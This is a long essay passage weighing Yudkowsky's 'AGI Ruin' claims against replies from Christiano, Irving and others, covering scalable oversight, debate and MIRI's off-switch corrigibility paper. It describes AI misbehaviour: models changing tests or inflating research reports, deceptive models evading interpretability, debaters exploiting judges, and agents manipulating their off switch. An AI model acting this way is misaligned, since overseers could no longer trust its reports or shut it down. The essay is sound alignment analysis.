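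Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to think this way and to look for the flaws in their own plans rather than leave that job to critics. The habit is useful, but in computer security there is also a test for it, because engineers learn what they missed when attackers break in. Alignment researchers can attack today's models, but nobody can yet attack the far more capable system Yudkowsky has in mind, so it is easy to mistake agreeing with him for having the skill.

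Yudkowsky's history is more complicated than point 39 suggests. A reader remarked that "the null string" did not quite fit his autobiographical essays. Yudkowsky amended it to a nearly empty string and named five people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had in effect told him that the subject was important. He said that none of them had argued him out of anything. He had also spent MIRI's first years trying to hasten advanced AI. By his own account he still meets his condition, since he corrected the mistake himself, but a funder applying that condition in 2001 would have turned him down.

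One researcher found the demand bizarre. He wrote that nobody has to discover climate change independently before helping to mitigate it, and that he could think of no other field with such a rule. The details he gave about himself fit Samuel Marks, then a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, who later led the experiment on finding a model's hidden objective.

Climate researchers who never spot problems unprompted will still learn from measured temperatures when they are wrong, but alignment researchers may have no comparable check. This is a good reason to want some people in alignment who find problems unprompted. Everyone else can still work on the long list of problems already known.

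### Geniuses from other fields

Yudkowsky argues in point 40 that paying famous geniuses $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. They made their names in fields where people soon find out whether a result is good, and they may do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others could easily see their brilliance, and those may not be the fields where humanity most needed it. The ability he wants is rare, so most of them would probably lack it. He allows that a highly talented person who is genuinely interested and has done the reading, especially one still in their twenties, has better odds than a random person.

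Aschenbrenner, who complained in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that no secret elite team was coming to solve the problem, was much more hopeful about such recruits. Funders can find out who is right by hiring accomplished outsiders and seeing what they do. Coefficient Giving has begun doing this with its grant for Tsimerman's institute.

Marks, an early case, studied p-adic Hodge theory at Harvard, a branch of pure mathematics far from AI. Less than two years after his doctorate, he and his colleagues published their hidden-objective experiment. Many people would call that a successful move into alignment. Yudkowsky might answer that the experiment did not address the core of the problem, and the argument would then shift from ability to who can recognise progress.

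### Who else could have written the list

Yudkowsky's hardest test, in point 41, is whether someone can write the list from scratch without prompting. He says a core alignment researcher needs this ability, and that reading the list and agreeing with it is not enough. Apparently nobody else had written it during the roughly five years he was busy with other things. He concluded that humanity had only one person who could, though he allowed that others might have the knowledge but be unable to write it up clearly.

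Nobody has been able to take this test since June 2022, because anyone who tries may have already read the list. We also can't distinguish people who couldn't have written the list from people who could have but had better things to do. But we can check whether other people had found the same difficulties earlier.

In a comment, Hubinger said he was confident that he, Christiano, Ngo or Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea on Yudkowsky's list. He matched the technical points to earlier publications, except for three that he described as answers to particular bad plans. He then picked three points at random and compared them with passages from the earlier work. A sceptical reader mostly accepted two of these matches but thought the third was wrong. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could not imitate human writing very well without doing dangerous thinking of its own,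 while Hubinger's passage was about whether imitation would be good enough to compete with other methods.

Another reader thought Hubinger had missed the real complaint, that nobody else seemed to be finding new difficulties. Yudkowsky invited him to name some that the list had left out. One suggestion in reply was that even excellent tools for looking inside a model cannot prove it safe unless people also know how it was trained, since a deceptive model might have hidden its deception as thoroughly as encryption hides a message. Yudkowsky encouraged the writer to expand the suggestions into a full post, but said he had been trying to list more central difficulties. Somebody then pointed out that people disagree about which difficulties are central.

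Christiano did not think anyone else should have been expected to write the list. He regarded it as mainly rhetoric or teaching. Its points had mostly been made before, and Yudkowsky had chosen them according to his own interests. Christiano said that more careful arguments about more important difficulties already existed, such as those in ARC's report on ELK. He named ten difficulties from the report, about half of which overlapped with the list. He thought the others were, if anything, more important, because they arise in strategies that developers might realistically use.

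One of the shared difficulties is that people make mistakes when they judge a system's answers, and a system trained on those judgements learns the mistakes. ARC argued that the reporter could learn to give wrong answers even if the operators of the chemical plant, in the example of the broken valve, made no mistakes in training. It could learn to report what is true of the valve or what a person would believe about it, and the answers would be the same as long as the person was right. But a system that understands the world well already has a model of how people think, and can easily reuse it to predict their answers. It would then give the wrong answer whenever the operators were fooled.

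Developers might try to prevent this by penalising slow answers, hoping that simulating a person takes longer than reporting a fact. Christiano described how the penalty could fail if a system works by searching for a good procedure and then running it. If the search takes most of the time, the system does best by choosing whichever procedure it can find soonest, even if that procedure is slow to run. The penalty would then do little to favour quick, honest answers.

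Another difficulty is that some harmful actions have no recognisable effects for many years, and by then the world may have become too complicated for anyone to judge whether the effects are bad.

ARC published these arguments before Yudkowsky published his list, so they are good evidence that he was not the only person who could find serious difficulties. Christiano made the comparison of their importance himself, and it involved his own organisation's work. The examples that he and Hubinger gave come from a handful of people, so Yudkowsky may well be right that the ability is rare, though not that he alone has it.

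Marks's comment shows why other people's silence is weak evidence. He had privately written down his disagreements with the list when it came out, and eleven of them matched Christiano's. He also had some that Christiano did not. For instance, he thought companies might have to solve some alignment problems early to have anything to sell, since nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

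Yudkowsky asked why he had kept this private. Marks replied that a proper post would have taken a lot of work, that he expected somebody better known to write a better one, and that he feared people would dismiss him as a newcomer with a shallow understanding. He had also been angry about the list and did not want it to show. Other commenters put some of the blame on Yudkowsky, saying that when a respected figure writes that most people's efforts are noise, people with something to contribute keep it to themselves.

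Marks had found faults in someone else's argument, which is not the same as finding a new danger. But his opinions on the subject were plainly informed, and Yudkowsky might never have heard them without Christiano's post.

### The corrigibility challenge

The most popular comment under the list claimed that many other people could have written a similar one. When readers asked Yudkowsky why he had not challenged anyone to try, he set a test in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He did not expect it to persuade anyone. He wrote that he did not much believe in such tests, because he would fail many that other people had built around something they found easy.

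Yudkowsky was writing a list of principles for making an AI corrigible, as part of his "tag", or turn, in a novel he was publishing online with a co-author. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that the novel includes a world with plans to build a limited AI in an emergency, using every safeguard its people have thought of. Yudkowsky had written about 2,200 words in an afternoon and intended to publish them in a day or so. He asked readers to do better before then.

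He gave two examples of principles at the level he wanted. A myopic system cares only about results in the near future. A quantilizer, an idea he credited to Jessica Taylor, picks at random from among the better options instead of taking the best one, which might score highest for some strange and dangerous reason. As far as he knew, he had invented all the other principles of this kind.

Kulveit and Lauro Langosco were among those who answered. One person wrote down fifteen ideas in about 40 minutes, including an AI that stays unsure what its task is and so keeps asking people. Somebody called the list the best so far. Another contributor focused mostly on the AI's surroundings rather than its goals, proposing special hardware, no way for the AI to change its own code, and simple circuits that would cut the power if anything looked odd. One entrant wrote past bedtime, after a pint, with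 help from an OpenAI language model. A self-described total amateur spent about an hour on the problem and advised anyone who could not do significantly better to pause before working on AI.

Christiano did not write a list. He doubted that the exercise was useful and expected the result to come down to taste. Instead he explained why corrigibility might be a natural category. Suppose a cleaner breaks a valuable vase. The owner would rather be told than find that the cleaner had swept up and said nothing, and would be angriest to discover a feeble attempt to hide it. But if the cleaner bought a matching vase and lied convincingly, the owner would notice nothing and be more pleased than in any other case.

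Highly rated behaviour therefore falls into two groups, one honest and one thoroughly deceptive, with badly rated behaviour in between. Some researchers hope that a system that starts out honest will have trouble moving to the deceptive group during training. Christiano did not think developers could rely on this. Still, one reader said his comment gave a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read.

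The challenge had no judging panel or marking scheme. Readers voted and left comments, and Yudkowsky published his own version in the novel. One reader pointed out that the people best able to answer were probably too busy to do it at such short notice.

The entries suggest that quite a few people can produce ideas of this kind when asked, but they cannot show who would have done so unasked, which is what Yudkowsky cares about in points 39 and 41. Poor entries would not have shown much either, given the deadline. Under strict marking, Christiano would have failed because he ignored the instructions.

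The AI Alignment Awards were closer to a proper test. They offered prizes for new contributions on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. The organisers received 118 submissions, awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and published the judges' comments on the winners. The entrants knew the problem in advance, but so do most researchers in most fields.

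### Whether the efforts add up

In 2023 Soares made a different complaint, that the field's best researchers do not "stack". If they did, four times as many of them would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he wrote, each newcomer with enough vision to lead research takes a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other, Wentworth's did not speed up either, and Kosoy's did not overlap with any of the others. Good support might make one such researcher about twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

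He did not think anyone was doing something wrong. New fields often start with individuals following their own intuitions, and later generations join whoever found something good. But this takes time. If every direction took 30 years to lead to a solution, the field would need 30 years no matter how many people worked on it.

As Soares acknowledged, some directions will be shorter than others, so extra people help a little. If each direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and all of them succeed, a single researcher needs 30 years on average. The quickest of three researchers working separately needs 20 years on average, the quickest of seven needs 15, and the quickest of nineteen needs 12. Three researchers whose work combined perfectly would need only 10, and no number of people working separately could beat that.

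Several readers answered him. One had simulated a case in which a few attempts are worth far more than the rest, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In that case, more people would help a great deal, although each attempt might still need a minimum number of years. Another objected to the standard he used, because joint projects hardly ever go four times as fast with four times as many people. A third blamed the habits of the online forums where much of this work appears, saying that people there get more credit for inventing their own version of an idea than for building on someone else's, whereas academic reviewers would make them build on the existing version. One reader wondered what the leading alignment researchers would put in an elementary textbook if they had to write it together.

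Parts of the field have become more cumulative since then. In 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic worked on the same question about neurons within months of each other, and Shone and Dunlap tried their tools on a hidden-behaviour test much like the one Marks and colleagues had used. Soares might not be impressed, since he was talking about people who open new directions, not about incremental work.

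Soares's account does not fit well with Yudkowsky's. He named five people with the vision to lead, while Yudkowsky had counted one. Soares had also said that he would think the odds favourable if there were a hundred fairly unrelated approaches. Funders who took that seriously would want people who see the problem differently from Yudkowsky, and they would not choose them by asking who could have written his list.

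### The version on MIRI's website

MIRI has an edited version of the list on its website, signed by Yudkowsky and last updated on 21 May 2025. It keeps the 36 technical points and the charge that the field is making no real progress and could not recognise such progress. The charge has one small change. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that researchers avoid harder projects "that they'll fail at", while the edited version describes failure only as likely.

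The website omits points 37 and 39 to 42, so it has nothing about bright-eyed beginners, the null string, geniuses from other fields or who counts as Yudkowsky's peer. His paragraph on the lack of a plan is also missing. The website keeps much of point 43, about what a world on course to survive would look like, but not the remark that everything had been left to "one tired guy with health problems".

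In the new version, Yudkowsky also complains that the people building advanced AI seem to use much less caution than engineers normally apply to keeping a bridge up. He says they worry about who will own the bridge and its pot of gold, not about how strong the steel has to be. Outsiders can investigate this charge without knowing whether a company's staff have a rare mental gift, by looking at what the company tests and how much effort it puts into finding its own mistakes.

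In the edited version, Yudkowsky still writes that in a better world, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". This fits badly with the points removed in editing, because that would be a large number of physicists, and few of them could have had an ability as rare as the one he described in 2022.

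## Whether anyone has a plan, and the plan to let AI do the research

In point 42 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people have a plan in the better world he imagines, where half the would-be string theorists have gone into alignment. They wrote it down several decades before reaching our current position, and anyone can read it. In our world, he says, every candidate plan has holes so large that he can point to them at once, and most organisations have no plan because he has not taken the time to shout at them about it. He thinks few of them even realise that a pretend plan would make them look better.

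In point 43, Yudkowsky says the people in charge in that world look for flaws in their own plans, instead of proposing solutions and leaving others to prove them wrong. When someone suggests a problem that might one day kill everybody, they answer with a way of dealing with it or a reason why it should not arise, rather than shrugging and saying they will have to wait for experiments. He adds that many such worlds will die anyway, because the problem is hard to solve at the first attempt.

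### How much of a plan anyone needs

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano doubted that worlds where humanity survives would have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and did not think Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice. The Apollo programme gives him some support. President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, and NASA did not announce how astronauts would reach the surface and return until July 1962. But people need to know more in advance if they cannot survive their first big failure, and NASA could survive terrible mistakes. After a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, its engineers redesigned the spacecraft and carried on.

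Christiano accepts part of this. He summed up the 2022 approach as learning about alignment if it turned out to be a real problem, and improving the methods along the way. He wrote that if the problem was severe and came on quickly, people would be much better off starting with a plan that looked like it could work on paper. He and Yudkowsky both saw the lack of such a plan as a weakness, but Yudkowsky also took it as a sign that humanity would not survive.

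A commenter discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later divided the book's pessimism into three claims. The first is that nobody has a plan that works even on paper. The second is that a plan that did would still fail at the first real attempt, much as a new rocket engine tends to blow up in its first full-scale test, however carefully engineers tested the parts. The third is that companies in a race would skip the precautions anyway. A better plan on paper would address only the first claim.

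### The plan the companies chose

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. The team aimed to build an AI that could do alignment research at roughly a human level, then use enormous amounts of computing power to scale up its work. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, praised the company for saying that superalignment was a different and harder problem than aligning present systems. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but AI companies kept the idea of using AI to do alignment research.

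Christiano had worked on a version of this plan years earlier, called capability amplification. Developers would start with a weak AI they could trust, have many copies of it work on a question together, and train a new AI to produce the group's answers by itself. They would then repeat the process with copies of the new AI. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that he could not see any concrete way for all the parts of the scheme to work at once. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them.

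In an August 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving described what he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were relying on. The companies try to train a good character into their models. They then use scalable oversight, in which models help supervise the training of stronger models, and watch closely for bad behaviour so that they can eliminate it. They disagree about what a good character involves. Anthropic explains its values to its models and adds a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Irving thinks the mixture could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

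Irving explains the difficulty by imagining a company that already has a perfect superintelligence. The company could use it to supervise the training of every weaker model that came before it, and all would go well, possibly with today's algorithms. But the weaker models come first and have to supervise the stronger ones, and nobody knows whether that works.

The companies have a plan, and outsiders know enough about it to criticise it. But the plan depends on AI systems working out how to align their successors, and somebody has to judge whether their answers are right. If Yudkowsky is correct that the field cannot recognise progress made by people, it will have the same trouble with progress made by AI.

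### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano wrote in 2022 that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every domain, including research. He was answering Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI's proposal for a pivotal act, a single action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. Christiano disliked the idea of pivotal acts, but he thought the claim was probably also wrong for contributions to alignment research. He expected AI systems to start suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes well before they could double the pace of AI research.

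Yudkowsky answers that a strong search will find whatever a flawed checker lets through. Suppose an AI considers a million possible methods for aligning its successor, of which ten are sound. The checkers approve all ten and wrongly approve one in a thousand of the others. About 1,000 unsound methods would then pass, so an AI that picked at random among the methods it expected to pass would submit a sound one only about once in a hundred attempts. A sound method would be the more likely result only if the checkers wrongly approved fewer than one in 100,000 unsound methods.

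With these invented numbers, Christiano could be right that checking is easier than producing, and the AI's advice would still be nearly useless. A lot depends on what the AI is trying to do. If it were trying to find a sound method, it would use its own judgement to look for one of the ten. But developers train it by rewarding answers that pass, so they can't assume it is aiming for anything beyond passing.

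Checkers might also fail to understand some designs even if they could see every part. Yudkowsky imagines showing people from centuries ago the design of an air conditioner. They could study it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know. He used the example to explain how an AI might manipulate its guards, since people understand their own minds so poorly. It applies equally well to a method for aligning a new kind of mind.

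Beth Barnes found a real case of a flawed checker when Irving hired her at OpenAI to test debate with people. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Barnes found and fixed several ways for the dishonest debater to win, until she reached one she could not fix. The dishonest debater could make a long, plausible argument with a mistake that neither debater could locate. Irving says later experiments were too weak to detect this problem. The honest debater could only say that the argument looked like mush, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

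Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It affects other kinds of scalable oversight too, because an AI can be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence that would refute it. Irving said in August 2026 that the field still had no good solution. The difficulty supports Yudkowsky's case, but Barnes discovered it through quick, cheap experiments with people, long before anyone had a dangerous system, which is how Christiano had said researchers could learn.

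Christiano based his claim about checking on experience in research and development, where people can usually settle whether an idea works by trying it. Some alignment work is like that. For example, the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked on failures that a program could measure. People can also check a mathematical proof or rerun an experiment. But the equivalent test of a method for keeping a superintelligence aligned would be to build one and see whether it stays aligned, which is the critical try. It may be very hard to check that the pieces of alignment research are good enough, even if most of them are easy to check individually.

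### Trusting an AI's opinion

Yudkowsky later asked a researcher who favoured handing alignment work over to AI how people could be justified in trusting an AI to report good arguments about alignment if they can't tell good ones from bad ones. He wanted a simple principle, without a big diagram in which a mistake could go unnoticed. He used Open Philanthropy's essay contest as an example, asking how anyone could use the judges' approval to train an AI that understood alignment better than the judges did.

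The researcher replied that an AI would get most of its ability from tasks that a computer can mark, and that people would need to judge its work only in the final stage of training. The researcher agreed that training it to repeat people's current opinions about alignment would go badly, but said it could instead learn how sensible people change their opinions when they meet new evidence. If the AI seemed competent, was not faking its good behaviour and stayed that way, people could let it think for a long time and expect a result about as good as they would have reached themselves with much more time.

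This is a better answer than trusting the judges. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can still notice when a person arguing about it ignores evidence or contradicts themselves. But judges who all find reassuring conclusions plausible will probably also think it reasonable when an AI moves towards such conclusions. The developers would also have to know that the AI was not faking, which is hard because today's models often suspect they are being tested.

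A critic in the same exchange questioned whether short pieces of reliable work add up to a long one. The researcher had suggested that an AI able to do three months of Yudkowsky's thinking might produce six months' worth by working with many copies of itself. The critic answered that some problems have to be solved one step at a time, so extra workers can't speed them up, and that copies working in turn would lose information at each handover. According to the critic, an organisation called Ought had run roughly this experiment years earlier, and it "did not work at all". The researcher replied that the scheme was only an illustration, and that AI systems would probably find more efficient ways to build safe successors.

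### An alchemy chapter and the reply to it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter that likens the alignment field to alchemy. Alchemists had recipes and high hopes, but no theory for predicting which recipes would work. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) put the same opinion more bluntly in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the risk from AI. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

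The comparison is fair in one respect, since even Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic do not fully understand why their best training methods work. But the book's argument against letting AI do the research does not depend on the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI of merely human ability could not solve alignment any more than people can. They argue that the job would need an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment.

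One reviewer replied that the job doesn't require such a clever AI. One that people could trust with a year-long research project would be enough, especially if developers ran thousands of copies. It would only have to build a slightly more capable and equally trustworthy successor, which would do the same in turn, so no system would have to align something vastly smarter than itself. As the systems became harder to check, more capable systems would be doing the checking.

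A reader who took the book's side thought this assumed what it needed to show. An AI that people could trust with a year of research would be closer to a solution to alignment than anything that existed, since Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Developers can automatically check whether Claude changed the tests it was supposed to pass, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or only better at escaping oversight.

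The same reader pointed out that small risks add up along the chain. If each system has a 98 per cent chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 82 per cent after ten generations and slightly less than half after 35. This assumes that the first system was aligned and that no later one can repair a mistake. The reviewer could answer that a slightly misaligned system might notice its fault and correct it. But it might also choose a successor with the same fault, making the mistake permanent.

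They also disagreed about whether solving one alignment problem helps with the next. The reader gave the example of a method that detects when a model is making up an answer, which would be useful but would do little to stop a model from flattering its users. If every level of ability brings its own kind of problem, experience at one level does little to qualify anyone to supervise the next. Chen and colleagues' training methods are some evidence for the more hopeful view, since the best of them still worked on models several times larger.

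Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma holds only if no AI can be both capable enough to help a great deal and weak enough for people to control. They do not show this, and thousands of competent AIs doing research quickly might achieve things that no single genius could. But such AIs would be useful only if developers stayed at that level for a while. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the hard part was stopping at a system that could do research by itself but was not yet much more capable than people. A company that reached that point ahead of its rivals would have strong reasons to use its AI researchers to build a better system.

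### Yudkowsky against Irving

Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by looking for their disagreements, each making a statement while the other raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, Irving held his hand high. They then discussed how Resolution was supposed to help, and spent much of the time on scalable oversight.

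Irving disagreed without being confident in the methods. In the interview with 80,000 Hours that month, he said that none of the methods people were applying would definitely work at scale, and that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. He places his hope in research that hardly anyone has done yet. A company can study only the models it has, none of which is superintelligent. Resolution also plans to write mathematical models of superintelligent systems, and to design small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle before the real systems run into it.

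Yudkowsky's best argument against debate, from his essay about belling the cat, is that adding judges does not cancel out a mistake they share. Training could make the problem worse by rewarding whichever debater learned to exploit the mistake.

In written comments on this problem, Irving treats debate as a shortcut through an enormous evaluation, in which people would divide a question into parts, divide those parts again, and answer all of them. The debaters choose one path through this evaluation, so the judge has to look at very little of it. Safety then depends on the full evaluation giving safe answers even if small things went wrong in it, and on training producing a system that behaves in line with one of those answers.

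Irving agrees that a bias shared by all the judges can break the first condition before the second matters. He calls this a big issue and is particularly concerned about safety research done by AI, because many organisations plan to supervise it this way and people are inclined to believe that a new safety scheme will work. But he thinks researchers may be able to design rules for debate that give correct results despite some kinds of shared error. If they can, the judges would only need to be free of the biases that the rules can't handle. That would answer Yudkowsky in principle, though somebody would still have to find out which biases the judges had.

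Irving also wants the two debaters to be the same model, or nearly so, with each able to examine the other's reasoning. Neither should then be able to hide a flaw it has found. This protection disappears if one debater is much stronger, and it does not by itself expose a flaw that neither can find.

Some evidence about human judges is encouraging. Perfil's *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found people were better at telling truth from error after watching AI systems debate. AI judges did not always improve and sometimes did worse. That is awkward for the companies, which will need AI judges once there is more work than people can read.

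People also face very persuasive opponents. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) describes systems that changed minds more effectively than human experts did. Persuasive debaters don't threaten the truth if the honest one is equally persuasive and can find the right evidence. When the honest debater can't find it, as in Barnes's experiments, a persuasive liar may leave the judge worse off than a clumsy one would.

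None of this tests a debate between superintelligent systems. Human debaters can go back and forth dozens of times, but Irving says that present models lose accuracy after a couple of turns and the argument falls apart. Results with present models would not show either that debate is safe with stronger systems or that it is hopeless.

### How well AI systems do research

The plan also needs AI systems that are good at research, and three reports from the second half of 2026 give some idea of how good they are. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate.

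In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

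The first two models also wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Epoch AI could see this because it could measure the results against the human method. Someone reading an AI's report on how to align a superintelligence would have nothing to compare it with. A model that has merely learned to write reports people like could mislead them as badly as a scheming one, especially if they were hoping for good news.

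OpenAI's own figures are more favourable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without any help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. These were ordinary jobs inside an AI company, far from the year-long projects in the reviewer's scheme, but the success rate doubled in seven months, so it would be unwise to assume that such projects will stay far beyond what agents can do.

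The reports fit Christiano's expectation that AI would become useful for research before it became catastrophically dangerous. They also suggest that the agents are better at doing the work than at judging it. If that continues, AI will speed up research with a clear measure of success more than research without one. Companies have clear measures for much of what makes a model more capable. They have some for alignment too, but not for the question Yudkowsky and Irving were arguing about.

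### Christiano in 2026

By November 2026 Christiano was again head of ARC, after leading AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed him as a private citizen. In Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading of models' work and fixes for their cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives each of today's approaches, taken alone, at most an even chance of keeping superintelligence under human control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Patel titles the last part of the interview "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it".

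This is closer to Christiano's 2022 reply than it sounds. He wrote then that no plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision, and he expected AI systems to speed up alignment research. Several approaches together might also have better odds than any one of them. Christiano also allowed in 2022 that AI might transform the world within months once it had a large impact.

The biggest change is in how much time is left to revise the plan. Christiano now gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers go at full speed. In 2022 he could answer Yudkowsky by pointing to how much researchers would learn from weaker systems. If he is right about the next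 year, they may have to learn much of it in months, with help from the systems they are trying to understand.

He is also less confident about the people who would have to do the checking. He told Patel that the companies' methods for assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. This is consistent with his old claim that checking is easier than producing, because a company can fail to make an easy check. But it means he now shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about whether anyone would recognise a bad answer in time.

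On point 42, Yudkowsky has the better of the argument. Hoping that AI systems will find the solution leaves no solution for anyone to check for flaws now, and Christiano himself had said it would be much better to start with something that worked on paper. He does propose a definite first step. He wants the companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, since a company whose work had leaked to China could no longer slow down if its own models started to go wrong.

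## Whether MIRI's own research record answers the charge

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, questioned how Yudkowsky could be so sure that alignment was hard. Christiano wrote that this confidence seemed to come largely from Yudkowsky's own experience of working on the problem. But he thought MIRI would probably not get far with most of the problems that established research fields deal with all the time. If he is right, MIRI's failure to solve alignment is weak evidence that alignment is unusually hard, because MIRI would probably have failed at an easier problem too.

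Christiano's example was corrigibility. Yudkowsky had called it unworkable and mentioned that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for it. Christiano answered that the failure was "not much evidence" that corrigibility was unworkable. He still thought alignment might well be very hard, and that people might fail at it even if it wasn't.

Christiano knew of no other achievements, such as reaching a technological goal, that would show that Yudkowsky's intuitions were reliable. He thought this was acceptable, but it meant that Yudkowsky had to support those intuitions with predictions or careful arguments. He compared the situation to mathematics. Someone who has proved many theorems may have excellent hunches about a new one, but when two such people disagree, they need a proof.

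### What a failed search can show

If MIRI's researchers were unlikely to find a workable formula for corrigibility even if one existed, their failure is only weak evidence that none exists. As an invented example, imagine 100 worlds, 50 of which contain such a formula, and suppose MIRI would find an existing formula 10 per cent of the time. MIRI then succeeds in 5 worlds and fails in 95, 45 of which contain a formula it missed. Learning that MIRI failed should therefore lower the estimated chance that a formula exists from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

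If MIRI would find an existing formula 80 per cent of the time, it would miss the formula in 10 of the 50 worlds that have one. It would also fail in the 50 worlds that have none, so a formula exists in 10 of the 60 worlds where it fails, or about 17 per cent.

| Chance that MIRI would find an existing formula | Chance that one exists, given that MIRI failed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
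| 80% | 17% |

Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about everything MIRI tried and still disagree about what its failure means. To resolve that, they would have to settle how able its researchers were, how long they searched and whether they looked in the right places.

Yudkowsky's other opinions make a high figure hard to defend. He thinks good solutions can take decades to find, even if they look simple afterwards. If so, a small team could easily miss one, however talented its members.

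He might reply that he cares more about whether anyone will find a solution in time. A team with a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing formula in a decade is likely to fail in the next decade too. Christiano's argument is encouraging only if other people would search much better than MIRI did. Christiano has some reason to expect they would, since he thinks society has hardly tried, and a mature research field has far more people and experience than MIRI ever had.

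### Why the off switch was hard

MIRI's main publication on this search is *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a short paper that sets five conditions for an agent with an off switch. The agent should shut down when someone presses the switch, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it creates should also obey the switch. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

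Any fixed reward for shutting down is likely to be too small or too large, so Soares and colleagues adapted an idea of Armstrong's and studied a reward that changes with the agent's plans. For every action, the reward makes up the difference between the score the agent expects if it keeps running and the score it expects if someone shuts it down. The agent then expects the same total either way, so it will not give up even a little of its score to change the chance of a shutdown.

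But this compensation also removes the agent's reason to make sure the switch works. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. If it ignores the off switch, it expects to score 100 points for its work. Making the machines obey the switch takes extra effort, which reduces the score to 99. The designers could impose a penalty of 1,000 points if the machines carry on after someone presses the switch, but the compensation would rise to 1,100 points and cancel the penalty. The agent still compares 100 with 99, so it writes software that ignores the switch.

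In the other failure, the agent arranges to be switched off when it gets a bad result. Suppose it scores 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its off switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score with the switch unpressed would be 10. If the switch were pressed, the agent would receive 10 points to match. It therefore expects 10 either way and builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that could not reach its own switch might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would switch it off.

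Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about possible outcomes might fix the second fault. The first fault looked harder to remove because it came from the compensation itself. They also saw a conflict between two of their conditions, since an agent that protects its off switch above all else could spend all its resources checking the switch repeatedly.

"Corrigibility" calls the problem wide open and predicts that the eventual theory of corrigibility will look nothing like its own. The paper is therefore good evidence against one family of formulas, but much weaker evidence against corrigibility in general.

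### Whether others have found a formula

Later researchers have made the obstacle more precise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the 2015 criteria across a class of situations in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or rewrite its own rewards. The proof applies to agents that maximise the total of present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

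*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way around the difficulty, using an agent that pursues only its immediate reward. The designers let the agent refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to block corrections by other means. They then score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused correction, and they give the agent that score even when it accepts. A small bonus for accepting makes the agent prefer to accept.

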